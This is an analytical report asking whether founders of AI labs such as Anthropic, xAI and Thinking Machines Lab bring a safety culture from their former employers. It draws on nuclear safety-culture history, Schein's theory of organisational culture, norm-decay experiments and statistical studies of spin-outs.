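# Do the founders of safety-focused AI labs bring a safety culture from their previous employer?

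## What a safety culture is, and who left which lab to found what

Several of the companies that train the most capable AI models began when researchers left an older one. OpenAI took many of its early researchers from Google. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and others have since founded Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. A new organisation of this kind is a spin-out, and the organisation its founders left is its parent. (A corporate spin-off is something else: there, a company splits off one of its own units.)

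Some spin-outs present themselves as the safer alternative, and their founders' record at a well-known lab often serves as the reason to believe it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, points out that leading experts can choose their employer and do move according to how serious a firm seems about safety. Investors, customers and lawmakers also have to judge this, mostly from outside, and a founder's biography is one of the few things they can check. Its value as evidence depends on what people carry from one employer to the next. They clearly bring their skills, but it is much less clear whether they bring a safety culture. To answer that, it helps to start with what the phrase meant in the industry that coined it.

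### A term from Chernobyl

A group of nuclear experts who advise the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in their 1986 report on the Chernobyl disaster. The term became popular before anyone had defined it precisely. The group's *Safety Culture*, published by the IAEA in 1991, defined it as the characteristics and attitudes in organisations and individuals which ensure that safety issues get, "as an overriding priority", the "attention warranted by their significance".

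The advisers meant attitudes as well as structures. They wrote that good procedures are not enough if staff carry them out mechanically, and they expected managers to respond, "But this is what we do already". They stressed this because of Chernobyl. In the IAEA's 1992 review of the accident, the same group found that Soviet regulations had contained many of the requirements of a safety culture, but nobody had enforced them. Staff at another plant, Ignalina, discovered the faulty control-rod design in 1983, but nobody corrected it, and three years later it probably helped to destroy the Chernobyl reactor.

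The IAEA's wording describes only good safety cultures, which is a drawback when comparing organisations. Under it, a plant where production always wins would have no safety culture at all, rather than a poor one. *What is safety culture?*, a guide from Britain's rail safety body, RSSB, lists several other definitions, including "the way we do things around here", and states that none is universal. A neutral definition suits AI labs better: a safety culture is the set of shared assumptions and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety when it conflicts with speed, money or status. Every lab has one in this sense, strong or weak. The condition about conflict matters most, since almost anyone will favour safety when they give up nothing for it.

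### Schein's three levels

The word "assumptions" comes from Edgar Schein, an MIT social psychologist whose account of organisational culture is still the standard one. In *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, Schein (2010) divides a culture into three levels by how easily an observer can see them.

Artifacts are the surface level of culture in Schein's account. They include offices, rituals, products, observable behaviour, charters, organisation charts and published lists of values. Espoused beliefs and values are the next level down, and consist of what members say they care about and how they justify what they do. Basic assumptions are the deepest level, and members take them so much for granted that they find any other behaviour hard to imagine. Schein regards these assumptions as the culture itself. He considers artifacts easy to observe but very hard to interpret. Egyptians and Maya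 both built pyramids, for example, but the Egyptian ones were tombs, while the Maya ones were both tombs and temples. Stated values can mislead too. Hewlett-Packard promoted teamwork, but engineers in its computer division found that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead.

Schein also describes how a group's assumptions form. A leader proposes something, such as more advertising when sales fall, and the group at first sees it as only the leader's opinion. If they try it and it keeps working, they stop debating it and eventually forget that it was ever in doubt. Schein writes that members of a new group bring learning from their earlier groups, but the new group then develops "modified or new assumptions" from its own history, and those make up its culture. So what a founder brings to a new lab starts as a proposal, and whether it becomes a habit depends on what happens there.

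A safety belief such as "it is worth delaying a release to run more tests" can rarely be tested cleanly, because when no disaster follows, it is hard to know whether the delay prevented one. Schein allows for beliefs that nobody can test in this way. They survive by social validation, meaning that members keep confirming them to one another. A belief in caution probably depends heavily on that validation, and so on who joins, who stays and who gets promoted.

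xAI, the company that Elon Musk founded in 2023, shows how far apart the levels can drift. By late 2025 it had many of the visible parts. One co-founder, Jimmy Ba, led research and safety efforts, according to Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, advised the company, and told critics that it had tested its Grok 4 model for dangerous capabilities, though Fortune (2025) noted that Hendrycks gave no results. There was a written policy as well, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), which opens with the assurance that xAI "seriously considers safety and security". Outside graders gave it some credit. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), xAI scored 50% on risk culture, level with Anthropic, while eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower. In xAI's case the graders cited a commitment to possibly survey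 employees for their views on future developments.

Two months later, half of the founders had left, including Ba. Hayden Field's *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (2026) quotes a former employee who told The Verge, "Safety is a dead org at xAI." Another said, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship and had pushed for a less restricted model. If that is accurate, the company had the artifact and the stated value, but its underlying assumption conflicted with both.

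Both accounts come from anonymous people who had left, and MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026) reported that Musk disputed the criticism, replying that safety was everyone's job. The IAEA's advisers also held that safety is highest only when everybody is dedicated to it, but they wanted an independent internal unit with a line to senior management as well. There are other signs that xAI's conduct falls short of its written policies. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported that the company breached its own rules within weeks of publishing them. A former engineer, Devin Kim, is suing over a dismissal in September 2025. Kim alleges that it followed repeated complaints about safety and came just before a planned presentation on the subject to xAI's leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). The claim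 is so far unproven. xAI has continued to publish safety policies, and in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), dated June 30, it promises a full risk assessment at least once a year.

### Five things that could move with people

Founders can bring skills, research plans, formal practices, a culture and incentives from their previous employer. These leave different traces, and evidence that founders brought one is not evidence that they brought the others.

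Skills transfer most easily, because much of what people know about training a large model, such as which settings fail or what a healthy training run looks like, has never been written down. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026), a history of the industry that maps about 60 people across some 40 organisations, records that Thinking Machines Lab started with several of the people who had led post-training on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Post-training is the stage in which developers shape how a trained model behaves. If a new lab quickly does what equally able outsiders cannot, it has probably imported know-how.

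Author lists and paper topics before and after a move are enough to show that a researcher brought a research plan to a new lab. At OpenAI, Jared Kaplan worked on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it, and that work became the basis of Anthropic's strategy. Chris Olah worked on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, at Google, then OpenAI, then Anthropic. This kind of transfer is little evidence of caution, because scaling laws guided the building of more powerful models at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

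Dated documents provide evidence of formal practices, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, release reviews or a safety framework (a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them). But a lab can copy these practices from a competitor's website without hiring anyone, and regulators can ask for them. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, includes a measure on promoting a "healthy risk culture". ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists what the Commission had in mind: tone from the top, incentives against excessive risk-taking, independence for the staff who assess risks, and reporting channels that people use and managers answer. Two labs that signed the code may look alike on all four, even if their founders learned different things at their previous employers.

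Culture is the hardest to observe, and Kroll and colleagues, drawing on the sociologist Susan Silbey, warn engineers against treating it as an operating system that one can install. Nuclear inspectors nevertheless have ways to assess it. The appendix to the IAEA's 1991 report lists many questions, and the best of them call for examples rather than opinions, such as whether anyone can name a promotion that depended on a candidate's attitude to safety, whether staff follow the procedure when a quicker method is available, and how the senior safety manager's standing compares with that of other department heads. The agency also sends assessors to sites, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes proposals to audit AI developers' safety culture too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) advises such auditors to ask whether a lab looks for hidden faults before they cause an incident,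 and not merely whether it has policies. Schein's method, as the website *Nuclear Safety Culture* quotes it, is to look for places where conduct and stated values disagree and then find out what is driving the conduct. Outsiders can do this mostly by watching what a lab does when caution conflicts with its other goals.

Incentives fit the list awkwardly, since founders leave their previous employer's salaries, shares and bosses behind. But they can rebuild similar incentives by raising the same kind of money or paying staff in the same way. Charters, share structures, funding contracts and pay schemes show whether they have. Incentives are easy to mistake for culture because both affect the same decisions. For example, shareholders and cautious safety researchers may agree on holding back a model that no customer is waiting for. The informative cases are those where financial incentives and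 caution conflict, but even then culture and incentives are linked. In Kroll and colleagues' account, a culture may permit a junior operator to overrule a senior one, but whether the decision stands depends on whether the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss.

### Who left which lab

The table gives founders and where they had worked. Most of the entries for companies follow Fletcher and Khan.

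| New organisation | Year | Founders and their former employers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | Ilya Sutskever (Google Brain), Greg Brockman (Stripe), Sam Altman (Y Combinator), Elon Musk (Tesla, SpaceX) and others |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah, Sam McCandlish, Ben Mann, Tom Brown (all OpenAI) |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC), non-profit | 2021 | Paul Christiano (OpenAI) |
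| xAI | 2023 | Elon Musk (OpenAI's board until 2018), Igor Babuschkin (DeepMind and OpenAI), Kyle Kosic (OpenAI), Jimmy Ba (University of Toronto) and eight others |
| Mistral AI | 2023 | Arthur Mensch (Google DeepMind), Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix (Meta) |
| METR, non-profit | 2023 | Beth Barnes (OpenAI, then ARC) |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Daniel Levy (OpenAI), Daniel Gross (Apple, Y Combinator) |
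| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | Mira Murati, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz, Lilian Weng, Andrew Tulloch (OpenAI), John Schulman (OpenAI, then Anthropic) and others |

Some of the founding years depend on which event counts as the founding. METR, which tests what AI models can do, began in 2022 as a team inside ARC and became independent the next year. Murati's group started work in late 2024 and announced the company in February 2025.

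A table also makes the movement between labs look simpler than it was. Besides Sutskever, Dario Amodei (in 2016) and Olah (in 2018) joined OpenAI from Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, and Babuschkin joined in 2020 from DeepMind, Google's London lab. Some people also returned to OpenAI after leaving. Kosic was back by mid-2024, as Mathews (2024) reported in *One of the original employees at Elon Musk's xAI has left*, and Zoph, Metz and their colleague Sam Schoenholz returned from Thinking Machines in January 2026.

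### The comparison a good answer needs

People in the industry readily explain a lab's behaviour by where its staff used to work. When Grok briefly blocked search results that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, xAI's chief engineer blamed a former OpenAI employee (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Fletcher and Khan reason similarly about whole labs. They see no systematic safety research in Grok's development, and contrast xAI with labs whose founders had firmer roots in the research culture of OpenAI or Google Brain. But Kosic came to xAI straight from OpenAI, and Babuschkin had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind. If working at those labs instils a safety culture, either it did not do so reliably here or the culture did not last at xAI.

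Comparing a spin-out with its parent is therefore necessary but not enough. If the two are similar, the spin-out might have inherited its culture, or both might be responding to the same market pressures. If they differ, the founders might have been reacting against the parent, or the people who left might simply have been unusual. The comparison also has to be with the parent as the founders knew it. For Anthropic, that is OpenAI in 2020, when it was much smaller and had not yet released ChatGPT.

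The second comparison is with labs of similar age and business whose founders came from elsewhere. Few labs qualify, because so many founders passed through Google or OpenAI. Mistral, with two of its three founders from Meta, is a partial exception, and DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, is a clearer one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to both, and also to xAI, which has OpenAI and DeepMind alumni. These three companies differ too much in country, owner and budget to isolate the effect of their founders' previous employers, but they show why Anthropic's record alone cannot establish that effect either. To support the claim that founders bring a safety culture with them, a spin-out would have to treat safety decisions that require sacrifices much as its parent did when the founders left, and differently from comparable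 labs with other origins.

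## Theory and laboratory experiments on how group habits persist or change

There are four main explanations for how a spin-out comes to treat safety as it does. Only the first, inheritance, involves founders bringing a culture from the parent company, knowingly or not. The second is reaction, in which founders build the opposite of what they disliked there. The third is selection, in which the people who left already differed from those who stayed, so the new culture comes from them rather than from the parent. The fourth is convergence, in which competition, investors, customers and law push labs towards the same behaviour, whoever founded them.

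For a lab whose founders left over safety, these lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | Where the new lab's habits come from | What to expect of a lab founded over safety |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | The parent | It handles most safety decisions as the parent did when the founders left, including those nobody argued about |
| Reaction | The quarrel with the parent | It is stricter on the disputed points and much like the parent elsewhere |
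| Selection | Convictions the founders would have held anyway | It is stricter on many points, but less so as other kinds of people join |
| Convergence | Rivals, investors, customers and law | Whatever it was like at first, it comes to resemble other labs of its size |

All four can be true of the same lab, because they apply to individual habits. A founder might copy the parent's code review system without thinking about it, deliberately reverse its release policy, and adopt a competitor's pay scale three years later because engineers keep leaving. Reaction and selection are the hardest to tell apart, since both produce a lab stricter than its parent. The best evidence for distinguishing them would be what the founders wrote or did before they joined the parent.

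### What founders copy, and why firms grow alike

The idea of imprinting goes back to a 1965 essay by the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe. Stinchcombe argued that the organisational forms people can invent depend on the social techniques available at the time, and that organisations keep features of their founding period long afterwards because tradition, vested interests and ideology make change difficult. This is a claim about periods more than about employers, although later writers often cite it as support for inheritance. On Stinchcombe's account, two AI labs founded in the same year should resemble each other even if their founders had never met.

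*Variation in organizational practices* (Feldman, Ozcan and Reichstein, 2020) gives the most useful account of how founders inherit practices from a particular employer, and lists four routes. First, founders learn routines at work and reuse them when a similar problem comes up. Second, they imitate when they are uncertain, because copying saves time and a familiar structure reassures investors, and they can copy their old employer most accurately because they have seen it from the inside. Third, they ask former colleagues for advice, which tends to reflect how the old firm did things. Fourth, people tend to spot business ideas close to their previous job, often ones that their employer turned down.

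These routes would not all carry a safety culture. Founders who imitate to reassure investors tend to copy what outsiders can see, which Schein calls artifacts. Routines and old friendships are more promising, because they can pass on unwritten habits. The route through business ideas mostly gives founders circumstances like the parent company's. If they choose a similar product, they also get similar customers and rivals, and may behave like the parent for that reason rather than because of what they learned there.

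Copying is also incomplete. Feldman and colleagues point out that founders saw only part of their old firm, that former colleagues disagree about how it worked, and that a new company in a hurry accepts a rough copy. This matters especially for safety, because a researcher may know exactly how their former employer trained its models without ever having attended a meeting where managers decided whether to release one.

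According to the same paper, firms converge because struggling firms copy successful ones, firms drop practices that they associate with others' failures, and some firms with unusual practices close. In one of its examples, a few day-care centres benefited from finding ways to need less involvement from parents, and other centres copied them when demand for their own places fell. Makers of hard disk drives began with different national styles of organisation and ended up with much the same global one. This process does not inherently favour caution or recklessness. If a careful lab wins customers, other labs will copy its care, but if its care seems to drive customers away, it will come under pressure to copy the others.

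### A model of leaving over a disagreement

Klepper and Thompson (2009), in *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs*, built a mathematical model of the reaction story. (Their "spinoffs" are what this report calls spin-outs.) A firm must choose a strategy, represented by a single number *x*. Nobody knows the best value, *θ*. The firm is worth *A* − (*x* − *θ*)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss in value. Each manager estimates *θ* from noisy signals, and the firm adopts an average of these estimates, weighted by each manager's influence.

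A manager who thinks the firm has chosen the wrong strategy expects it to lose Δ², where Δ is the gap between the manager's own estimate and the firm's strategy. Founding a new firm costs *k*, so the manager leaves as soon as Δ² is at least *k*.

Managers who receive different signals should still end up agreeing if they start with the same beliefs and honestly tell one another what they now think. To make disagreement last, Klepper and Thompson assume that one manager has better information than the rest and knows it, while the others believe that everyone is equally well informed. They had in mind cases like Olds Motor Works, an early car maker whose controlling investor, Samuel Smith, had little experience of manufacturing and clashed with its founder, Ransom Olds, over what to build and how.

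In an invented example of this mechanism, five managers with no prior view must decide how many weeks of testing a model needs before release. Four have each seen evidence that points to 4 weeks, and the fifth has seen evidence that points to 14. The four weight everyone's evidence equally, so they each estimate 6 weeks. The fifth knows that their own evidence is four times as precise as anyone else's, so they give it four times the weight and estimate 9 weeks. If all five have equal influence, the lab settles on 6.6 weeks.

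The fifth manager's gap is then 2.4 weeks, and its square is 5.76. If founding a new lab costs 8 on the same scale, the manager stays. Suppose a new chief executive then stops listening to this manager. The lab moves to 6 weeks and the gap grows to 3. Its square is 9, which is more than 8, so the manager leaves. Klepper and Thompson use this effect to explain why spin-outs are more common around acquisitions and changes of chief executive. For instance, the chip maker AMD began after Fairchild Semiconductor hired a new head from Motorola, who clashed with Fairchild's marketing chief, Jerry Sanders.

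Cheaper funding can have the same result without any change at the old lab. If investors reduce the cost of founding from 8 to 5, the original gap of 2.4 weeks is enough. So when money for new AI labs is plentiful, a departure over safety may reflect a fairly small disagreement. The departure also changes the old lab, which goes from 6.6 weeks to 6 without its most cautious manager. The two labs then differ by 3 weeks, and the split itself created some of that difference.

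In the model, people who leave are better informed only because Klepper and Thompson assumed it, so the model is not evidence that people who leave over safety are usually right. Klepper and Thompson admit that the superior performance of spin-outs is "virtually built into the model". Other economists have assumed instead that managers are overconfident. The fifth manager would leave at the same moment even if the manager's evidence for 14 weeks were no better than anyone else's, as long as the manager believed it was better.

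A model can also sustain a disagreement by letting managers arrive with different beliefs, as Klepper and Thompson's does to some extent. Reaction then becomes hard to distinguish from selection. A manager could write the same resignation letter whether he came to want nine weeks because of something that happened at the parent company (reaction) or had wanted nine weeks since his first day (selection).

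The model covers only one choice, expressed as a number, but a real lab makes hundreds. Founders who quarrelled with the parent company over one choice have little reason to change the rest. For example, Spectra-Physics considered making its helium-neon laser smaller but decided against it, so an R&D manager who had worked on the project left and helped to found Uniphase, which made small helium-neon lasers. Some quarrels are broader. Charles Sporck left Fairchild for National Semiconductor over lack of recognition and meagre stock options from a distant owner, and a founder with those complaints may well redesign how a company rewards people and who decides what.

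But even a broad disagreement covers only what people noticed. Schein's basic assumptions are by definition taken for granted, so people rarely resign over them, and founders are likely to take them along. People who leave a lab because it tests too little might never have questioned its belief that a lab should train the largest model it can afford. Feldman and colleagues' survey of Danish firms is consistent with this, since founders who had left in disagreement still resembled their old employers. A spin-out could therefore differ sharply from its parent on the one matter its founders talk about and inherit nearly everything else.

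### A planted norm and its decay

Any safety culture that founders bring from a previous employer has to survive the arrival of people who never worked there. Social psychologists have studied a small version of this problem with an optical illusion. A stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move, and people who estimate the distance aloud together settle on a shared figure because there is no true distance to find. According to the encyclopedia article *Autokinetic Effect*, one member with extreme judgments could raise the whole group's figure, and the group kept to it after a newcomer replaced that member.

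In 1961, Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell tested how long such a norm would last. MacNeil and Sherif describe the design in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*. Without accomplices, participants estimated the movement at about 4 inches. Jacobs and Campbell placed accomplices in the groups who reported 15 or 16 inches, then replaced one member at a time with a newcomer, starting with the accomplices. Each replacement began a new "generation". In the strongest version, three accomplices sat with one real participant, so the group was made up entirely of real participants only from the fourth generation onwards.

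The judgments fell sharply towards the natural figure in every version, including the strongest, which Jacobs and Campbell had thought might create a tradition that lasted without any visible decline. Some of the exaggeration lasted for several generations after the last accomplice had left. The number of accomplices made little clear difference. Jacobs and Campbell's explanation was that each newcomer followed the older members but guessed slightly lower, and the next newcomer then learned from that lower guess.

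MacNeil and Sherif suspected that the norm had been too strange to last. It was about four times the natural figure and allowed only an inch of variation. They ran the experiment again with groups of four high-school students, each of whom made 30 judgments per generation, and had accomplices establish norms that allowed more variation. The accomplices' estimates centred on 12 inches in some groups and 18 in others. The accomplices left one by one over three generations, and eight more generations followed without them.

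| Generation without accomplices | Norm of 9–15 inches: judgments still in range | Median (inches) | Norm of 15–21 inches: judgments still in range | Median (inches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 11.2 | 63% | 16.5 |
| 2 | 83% | 10.5 | 28% | 12.5 |
| 4 | 72% | 9.5 | 5% | 7.7 |
| 6 | 37% | 8.2 | 1% | 6.5 |
| 8 | 27% | 7.5 | 2% | 6.0 |

Groups that had never met an accomplice had a median estimate of 4.5 inches by their eighth generation. Estimates in the groups with a planted norm moved toward the same level, but took much longer to get there when the norm was moderate. From the fourth generation on, the groups that had started with the higher, extreme norm gave lower estimates than those that had started with the moderate one. There were only two groups for each norm, so the exact percentages mean little, but it is clear enough that the moderate norm lasted longer. MacNeil and Sherif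 also doubled the distance to the light, so their results are hard to compare directly with those of 1961.

For an AI lab, the natural figure would be the amount of caution the staff and the market would settle on if the founders had never expressed a view. A lab that asks for somewhat more might keep the habit through a long period of turnover, while one that asks for far more might lose it quickly. Dilution and convergence both move a lab towards the industry's normal practice, so the drift alone cannot show which is responsible. Its timing is more informative, because dilution should follow hiring, while convergence should follow events such as a rival's release or a new funding round.

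In a 1971 experiment closer to office life, which MacNeil and Sherif also summarise, Karl Weick and David Gilfillan gave groups of three a target number. Without talking to the others, each member had to offer a digit so that the three digits added up to the target. The experimenters assigned each group either an easy or a complicated procedure for doing this, and replaced members over 11 generations. Groups given an easy procedure kept it to the end, although other procedures would have worked just as well, while those given a complicated one had switched to an easier one by the fourth generation.

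This is discouraging for safety culture. An arbitrary habit can last indefinitely if it is no burden, and an inherited five-minute safety ritual may last a long time. But the habits that matter take time and money, and the groups dropped that kind of habit.

### From ten people to thousands

In all these experiments, a single newcomer joined a group in which the older members were the majority, whereas in a fast-growing company newcomers can outnumber the older members. MacNeil and Sherif mention that before the Second World War, enlisted men in the United States Army addressed officers in the third person, as in "Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?" The old soldiers taught this custom to the first conscripts with some success, but a year into the war only a few of the old soldiers still followed it. One reason was that the conscripts greatly outnumbered them. The conscripts also came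 from a society with no such custom and had a better chance of becoming officers themselves.

A lab that grows from ten people to 2,560 has doubled eight times. Each doubling adds one newcomer for every existing employee, compared with one for every three in the laboratory experiments, and by the end the original ten make up 0.4% of the staff. As an illustration, suppose the founders' extra caution counts as 100 and each intake picks up nine-tenths of the existing staff's average caution. After eight doublings the average is about 66. If each intake picks up only seven-tenths, the average falls to about 27. Both figures are optimistic because they assume that the older staff never drift, which they did in the experiments. The result depends heavily on how much caution each intake absorbs. Slow growth probably helps, because a newcomer surrounded by experienced colleagues should absorb more.

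Labs can also choose whom they hire, whereas the experimenters deliberately did not select their participants. If a lab's reputation attracts applicants who already care about safety, newcomers may arrive with at least nine-tenths of the founders' caution. In that case growth does little harm to the culture, and selection sustains it long after the founding. But a lab that becomes rich and famous may also attract people who come for the money or prestige, and it then has to tell the two groups apart in interviews.

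Written rules are another defence. Zucker (1987) reviews theories of how organisations make practices permanent, and lists among the defining features of such practices that they are part of formal structures and are not tied to particular people. MacNeil and Sherif's example of a thoroughly arbitrary system that has lasted for centuries is English spelling, which dictionaries have surely helped to preserve. A lab's equivalents would be a safety framework, or a committee that can stop a release. But Weick and Gilfillan's result suggests that labs should not rely on these too much. The experimenters told every newcomer the group's procedure, and the groups still abandoned the difficult procedures.

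### When two groups have to work together

New labs usually hire people from several other labs, each with its own habits, so growing is like going through a series of small mergers. In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure* (2003), Weber and Camerer created such mergers in a study of students at Caltech and Carnegie Mellon.

Each laboratory "firm" consisted of a manager and an employee, who both had the same 16 pictures of offices. The experimenter showed the manager eight of them in a certain order, and the manager had to describe them so that the employee could pick them out. Both earned more if they finished sooner. Over 20 rounds, pairs developed a private shorthand. One pair began by describing a picture at length as two men and a woman looking at charts on a screen, and ended up just calling it "PowerPoint". Another pair named a picture after a professor whose class they were both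 taking. The average time fell from 249 seconds in the first round to 48 in the last.

Weber and Camerer then merged pairs, so that one manager directed both their own employee and one from another firm. The average time rose to 130 seconds. All 11 merged firms were slower in their first five rounds than their members had been just before the merger. In the last five of their ten rounds they still averaged 61 seconds, compared with 52 before the merger. Five groups that had three members from the beginning learned as fast as the pairs did, so the larger size didn't cause the slowdown.

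The participants underestimated how long the merged firms would take. Asked beforehand to predict the average time, with a cash bonus for accuracy, they guessed 69 seconds, but the actual average was 86. Afterwards they tended to blame one another. On a nine-point scale of competence, the employees who had changed firms rated their old manager 6.7 and their new one 4.8, although the problem was that the two firms had different names for the same pictures.

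Colleagues who leave together to found a spin-out take their shorthand with them, so they have a better chance than a single founder of reproducing how things worked at the parent. Problems start when they hire people who learned other meanings for the same phrases, and "safe enough to release" could easily be one of them. Accounts from people on either side of a split also need careful reading, since they may blame bad character for what was partly a clash of habits.

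We can learn less from this experiment about priorities, because everyone in it wanted to finish quickly and the only difficulty was understanding each other. Two groups at an AI lab may understand each other and still disagree about whether to delay a product. Weber and Camerer also ask whether a culture can survive after all the original staff have left, but they leave that question for later research.

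### Pay, law, rivals and founders who stay

The students judging the light neither gained nor lost anything by sticking to the group's figure. At an AI lab, people who hold out for more testing may be delaying a launch that affects the value of their own shares. A norm that costs people money ought to decay faster than the one in the dark room did. Competition probably speeds the decay too, and no group in these experiments had a rival. A legal minimum would stop the decline at some point, but it could also encourage a lab that had been doing more to treat the minimum as sufficient.

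The experiments also don't test habits that people hold with conviction. MacNeil and Sherif concede that nobody's sense of self depends on how far a light moves, and they note that political and religious attitudes can last for generations, even when circumstances have turned against them. Some people at AI labs hold their views on catastrophic risk that strongly. If there are enough of them, the experiments may understate how durable a lab's culture is.

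The biggest difference between these experiments and a lab is that the people who planted the norm soon left, while founders often stay for years and decide whom to promote. MacNeil and Sherif's figures suggest how much staying matters. In the last generation that included an accomplice, who was one of four people, 97% of all judgments fell within the moderate norm and 79% within the extreme one. By the second generation without an accomplice, those figures were 83% and 28%. One accomplice was enough to maintain even an unreasonable norm for a while, but that person made up a quarter of the group and could be heard by everyone in the room.

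## Statistical studies of founders and the employers they left

Researchers have looked for inheritance by comparing start-ups in several industries with the firms their founders came from, and have generally found some resemblance. The better studies also compare the start-ups with firms where the founders never worked.

### Employee reviews of American technology companies

*Cultural Spawning* (Ahn and Greve, 2025) is the study closest to the question of whether founders take a culture with them. Ahn and Greve took US technology start-ups from Crunchbase, a database of young companies, and measured culture through employee reviews on the website Glassdoor. They used a topic model, a program that groups words by how often they occur together, to sort the text into 30 cultural elements, and gave each company a profile based on which elements its employees wrote about. They then matched each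 start-up with a similar company that had no tie to the founder's previous employer. On average, the start-up's profile was closer to that employer's than the matched company's was.

The twins help to rule out convergence. If customers, rivals and investors were pushing every start-up in a field the same way, the twin would be just as close to the parent. Reviews also come mostly from people who did not found the start-up, so a founder's sincere belief that the new firm is nothing like the old one has little influence on the result. But Glassdoor reviewers mostly care about their managers, pay and hours, and will rarely describe how a company decided whether a product was safe to release.

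Transfer was stronger when the founder had spent longer at the parent, when the elements of the parent's culture fitted together well, or when the culture was unusual compared with other companies'. Ahn and Greve treat culture as a toolkit of habits and problem-solving methods that people draw on when they need them. On this view, the conditions make sense because founders need time to learn these habits and methods, those that work together are easier to rebuild as a set, and founders can't learn rare ones just by working somewhere else.

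### Applying the conditions to OpenAI

These conditions allow a rough forecast for the people who left OpenAI, but averages across many start-ups can't show what happened at any one of them.

Judged by tenure alone, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab should resemble OpenAI more than Anthropic does, and xAI should resemble it less. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020, Dario Amodei had been there for over four years and Chris Olah for about two. OpenAI was only about five years old, so nobody could have been there much longer than that. Ilya Sutskever stayed for more than eight years before founding Safe Superintelligence, and Mira Murati for about six before starting Thinking Machines Lab. Igor Babuschkin of xAI joined OpenAI only in 2020. However, Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and helped make its culture, so any resemblance between it and Safe Superintelligence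 might only reflect his own preferences.

The parent company's unusualness suggests the opposite. OpenAI was unusual in 2020 because it was a non-profit controlling a capped-profit company, and some of its staff worried openly that their own research might cause catastrophes. By the time Sutskever and Murati left in 2024, it was selling ChatGPT to a mass market and had several similar competitors. Anthropic's founders left a more unusual workplace and, on Ahn and Greve's evidence, should have taken more of it with them.

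Coherence is the most doubtful of the three for safety. OpenAI's staff in 2020 seem to have broadly agreed that larger models would keep getting better, but they disagreed about how to weigh safety against other goals, and a group of them left over it. Ahn and Greve measured the coherence of whole cultures, so their result may not apply to single issues. If it does, Anthropic's founders would have been more likely to bring the belief in scale with them than any particular attitude to caution.

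Founding teams also differ in how many employers their members came from. Ahn's *Agreeing to Be Different* proposes that co-founders with very different backgrounds tend to settle cultural disagreements by falling back on what they all take for granted, which produces a fairly ordinary culture, and that this tendency is stronger when they have similar power. Anthropic's eight founders all came from OpenAI, so they had little need to compromise between employers. xAI's twelve came from several places, so Ahn's argument would predict a more conventional culture there, but Musk had far more power than the other eleven, which weakens that prediction.

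### Ninety-one Danish start-ups

Feldman and colleagues studied specific practices rather than culture in general. In 2009 Denmark's national statistics office surveyed established firms about these practices and separately surveyed people who had founded a company between 2001 and 2006. The researchers linked founders to their former employers, which produced a sample of 91 start-ups, each with its own parent firm.

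The surveys covered ten practices. Four concerned how the firm is run: how many outside sources of information it uses, how open its communication channels are, how much it wants staff to follow formal procedures, and whether formal leaders have the final say. The other six concerned personnel: how much weight the firm gives to industry experience and to initiative when it hires and promotes, how much it emphasizes job security, job rotation and mixed teams, and what share of staff can earn individual bonuses.

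To compare two firms, the researchers took the gap between their answers on each practice, divided it by the largest gap possible, and subtracted the result from 1. The average over all the practices is the similarity index, which runs from 0 (as different as possible) to 1 (identical). With invented answers for three of the practices, the calculation looks like this:

| Practice | Start-up | Parent | Largest possible gap | Similarity |
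|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open communication (scale of 1–7) | 6 | 4 | 6 | 1 − 2/6 = 0.67 |
| Outside sources of information (0–10) | 5 | 8 | 10 | 1 − 3/10 = 0.70 |
| Staff eligible for bonuses (%) | 20 | 20 | 100 | 1 − 0/100 = 1.00 |

The average is 0.79. (In the real study, the researchers first adjusted each answer for what was normal in the firm's industry.)

Pairing every start-up with every established firm gave 8,281 comparisons, and in 91 of them the established firm was the start-up's parent. The baseline similarity was 0.766, and similarity to the parent was 0.023 higher, or about 3%. On a seven-point question, that puts the start-up's answer roughly one-seventh of a point closer to its parent's.

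That effect is small, though not quite as small as 3% sounds, because Danish firms were all fairly similar. The index's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread, was only 0.075, and the parent's advantage was about three-tenths of that. Assuming a bell curve, which the scores roughly followed, an unrelated firm picked at random would resemble the start-up more than its own parent did about four times in ten.

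*Falling Not Far from the Tree* (2019), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reported a larger figure from the same surveys. The overlap in practices was "almost 10% greater" between a start-up and its parent than between the start-up and other established firms. The effect has the same direction in both papers, but its size evidently depends a good deal on the method, since the later paper used a different statistical technique.

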